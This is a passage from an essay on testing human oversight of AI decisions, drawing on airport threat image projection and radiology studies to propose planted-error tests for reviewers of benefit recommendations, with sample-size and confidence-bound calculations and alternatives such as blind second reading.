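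The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in these tests, so TIP does measure some skill at detecting real items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, which was lower than their TIP hit rate. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on TIP should not be expected to find 90% of real threats.

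Unrealistic images probably explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection*, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto bags.

The TIP data also leave out false alarms, which matter because a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags were rightly rejected because they contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out.

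Results from one workplace are a poor guide to another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 21% in the covert tests at the European airport.

### Why people miss rare errors

A regulator could quickly test reviewers with an exam in which half the AI outputs are wrong, but the result would probably overstate their catch rate in live work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

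*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 study using an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose about fourfold.

The best evidence from professionals at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, knowing they were in a study.

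| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work, and all six readers in the later session found seven of those 15. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancers were, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But radiologists would presumably try harder with what seemed to be real patients, and they still missed more cancers during normal work.

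If these had been AI errors, the study session would have shown a catch rate of 88%, and normal work only 70%. For reviewers who never overrode a correct output, those rates give risk reduction factors of 8.3 and 3.3. The study session would also have overstated how often reviewers wrongly override the AI, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change, and professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers couldn't obtain usable data for more than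 half of the eligible comparisons.

Almost all of this research concerns searching images. A caseworker who sees one bad recommendation in 200 may plausibly also start to assume that the next one is fine, but these experiments did not test that. Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to it, based on an experiment with 60 people.

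If the effect does carry over, making an AI system more accurate will also lower its reviewers' catch rate, because they will see fewer errors. A catch rate measured on the old version would then be too high for the new one.

### Proposals for testing human oversight

In his 2021 paper on the flaws of human oversight policies, Ben Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that people can perform the oversight it plans. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green calls this a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight, and it would reverse the usual burden of proof.

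In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how an auditor could check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They expect the methods to range from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

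Checklists are easy to use, but a company could tick every box while its reviewers approved everything. Empirical tests provide real evidence, but they require people who can design them, and a result from hiring may not apply to medicine. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result. They consider finding a workable middle ground one of the main tasks for the near future. They warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

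Their suggested trigger seems too weak. The benefits office described earlier could have trained caseworkers, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and so get a clear checklist result that wouldn't trigger the test. It would be better to require the test whenever a company wants credit for its reviewers. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias could be a step in this direction.

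### A planted-error test for AI review

For an AI system that recommends housing benefit decisions, a planted-error test could work as follows.

1. Choose errors that the system really makes. The office collects them from appeals, complaints, audits and tests before release, and sorts them by type, such as misread incomes and overlooked exceptions. The planted set should contain each type about as often as it occurs, with extra examples of the most harmful ones, which the office then analyses separately.
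2. Build the cases. The office takes closed claims for which it knows the right answer, changes the names and other identifying details, and attaches a wrong recommendation of the kind the system produces, including its usual explanation. An error that a person has invented may be easier to spot.
3. Insert them at a realistic rate. If the system is wrong on 5% of claims and the office adds one planted error per 100 claims, caseworkers see about 6% wrong recommendations. Adding 20 per 100 would speed up the test but would also make errors far more common than usual.
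4. Record catches, counting only the cases in which the caseworker reaches the right decision.
5. Record wrong overrides. The office can plant some correct recommendations too, as Evans and colleagues did with their healthy cases, or have experts check a random sample of ordinary ones.
6. Repeat the test after each model update, and whenever the reviewers or their workload change substantially.

The choice of planted errors affects what reviewers learn as well as what the test measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a rare letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed in extra trials with a T and showed the answer after each one, the students found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, where people looked for either a T or an O, the extra trials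 mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in those trials.

If an office plants only misread incomes, its caseworkers may get better at catching those without getting better at catching overlooked exceptions. If planting errors makes reviewers more alert, they may catch fewer errors once it stops. A regulator who grants credit based on these tests should therefore require the company to continue them.

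It is less clear how soon reviewers should be told their results. Airports tell screeners immediately. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people even more inclined to say a target was absent, probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Summary feedback had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

### How many planted errors are enough

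If reviewers catch all n planted errors, the calculation used earlier for FDA's 15-user tests supports a catch rate of at least c, at 95% confidence, when:

cⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c)

| Catch rate supported | Planted errors needed, with no misses | Risk reduction factor if reviewers never spoil a correct output |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 2 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 5 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 10 |
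| At least 95% | 59 | 20 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 100 |

If a team reviews 1,000 recommendations a week and the office plants one error per 100, that makes 10 planted errors a week. Testing for a 90% catch rate then takes about three weeks. Testing for 99% takes about seven months, and the developer may well have updated the model by then.

Good reviewers will often fail a test that allows no misses. A team that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. To avoid this, the office can plant more errors and allow a few misses. One miss in 46 also supports a catch rate of at least 90%, as do two in 61 and three in 76.

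The office has to fix the number in advance. A team with a true catch rate of 88% has a 2.5% chance of passing the 29-error test. If the office could run the test 20 times and report only the best result, that chance would rise to about 39%.

### A test with misses

A real test will probably produce many misses, judging by the experiments with clinicians. Suppose the benefits office plants 100 errors and its caseworkers correct 80. The observed catch rate is 80%, but a somewhat worse team could have done as well by luck. The office should therefore claim no more than the lower confidence bound, which is the catch rate at which a team would have only a 5% chance of correcting 80 or more. In this example, the bound is about 72%.

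For wrong overrides, the cautious estimate is the upper bound. If experts check 500 correct recommendations and find that caseworkers wrongly changed five of them, or 1%, the upper 95% confidence bound is about 2.1%.

If the AI system is wrong on 5% of claims, the observed rates give a final error rate of:

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.95%

That is a risk reduction factor of about 2.6. The cautious bounds give:

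0.05 × 0.28 + 0.95 × 0.021 = 3.4%

The factor is then only about 1.5. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

More than half of the cautious error rate comes from wrong overrides, so the office would gain a lot by checking more correct recommendations. If the experts checked 2,000 and found 20 wrong overrides, the observed rate would still be 1%, but the upper bound would drop to about 1.5% and the factor would rise to about 1.8. Companies therefore have a reason to collect better evidence, since they earn more credit for the same performance when they run a larger test.

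The calculation treats the 100 errors as independent, but they aren't quite. If ten caseworkers each see ten errors and two of them approve everything, the 20 misses come from two people. The uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives, especially if the office wants to apply the result to new staff. The result for each person is also very imprecise. A caseworker who catches eight out of ten errors could have a true catch rate as low as 49%.

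### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Airports have used threat image projection (TIP) for many years and still have this problem. Archived errors from the AI system should be more realistic than computer-generated images of guns, but an office can't plant a kind of error it hasn't discovered. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore no evidence that reviewers will notice a new kind of failure.

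Planted files also don't work well when reviewers meet the person concerned. The loan officers in Zhejiang interviewed every applicant, so a fictitious file would have left them with no one to interview. A lender could hire actors with prepared histories, much as airports recruit people to carry weapons through a checkpoint, but each test would cost far more than planting a file.

Even with ordinary files, planting one case per 100 adds about 1% to the reviewers' work, which most employers could probably manage. Preparing the cases and establishing the right answers may take more work, particularly for a small company. Airports reduce this work by using shared image libraries. The maker of an AI system could similarly give its customers a library of the system's known errors. An independent body could approve the library, since the maker would have a reason to choose easy errors.

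Workers may reasonably object to secret tests of their performance. The airport screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, and Evans and colleagues' radiologists consented in writing. Neither group knew which cases were planted, so an employer can tell workers about the programme without spoiling the test.

Employers should be much more careful about judging individuals than teams. Buser and colleagues estimated how many fictional images an airport needs to tell good screeners from bad ones. The average was 125 images per screener in six months for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 214 for 0.8, the minimum recommended when a result has consequences such as compulsory retraining. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Few AI reviewers would see 214 planted errors in six months at a realistic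 rate. A regulator doesn't need individual scores, because credit for human review depends on the team's catch rate.

A planted error could hurt someone if staff acted on it as if it were real. A wrong recommendation in a real patient's file, for example, might reach the pharmacy. Evans and colleagues kept their test cases out of real care by giving them fictitious names and numbers and blocking them from official reports. A radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test.

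A test of human reviewers should similarly use fictitious people, and the software should stop every planted case from taking effect whether or not the reviewer catches the error. Real people can still suffer if the test delays their cases, so a hospital shouldn't plant cases in an emergency queue. If an organisation can't guarantee that planted cases will stay out of its live records, it should test on a separate copy of the system and accept that reviewers will probably know they are being tested.

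### Alternatives to planted errors

Other methods avoid some of these problems but have their own.

| Method | What happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | The AI runs on live cases, but its output doesn't affect them | Nobody is at risk from an AI error | If reviewers can't see the output, there is no catch rate; if they can, they know that nothing depends on them |
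| Blind second reading | Another person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the first decision | It includes real errors of every kind, and also finds wrong overrides | It needs many cases when errors are rare |
| Audit of past decisions | Experts compare old decisions with what happened later | It doesn't affect current work | The outcome is often unknown, or influences the expert |

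Blind second reading is probably the best of the three for measuring a catch rate. But if the AI system is wrong 1% of the time, the organisation needs about 10,000 second readings to find 100 errors, whereas it can plant 100 itself. A third person also has to settle disagreements and, because both readers can make the same mistake, check some of the cases on which everyone agreed.

Adding a second reader may help catch errors at least as much as planting them does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. But a second reader costs much more, and an organisation that only adds one still won't know how many errors both readers miss.

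Audits are useful where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as when a bank follows up overridden loans. They are less reliable when an expert must judge whether an earlier reviewer should have noticed something. Evans and colleagues report that such audits have produced estimates of missed cancers ranging from 10% to 35%, partly because some experts already know that the patient later had cancer.

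An organisation could combine planted errors with a smaller programme of blind second reading, just as airports use covert tests alongside threat image projection (TIP). If the AI system errs 5% of the time, 2,000 second readings should turn up about 100 real errors. Suppose the reviewers had corrected 60 of those but caught 80 of 100 planted errors. The planted errors were probably too easy, and the organisation should base its claimed catch rate on the 60 real errors corrected, which gives a lower confidence bound of about 51%.
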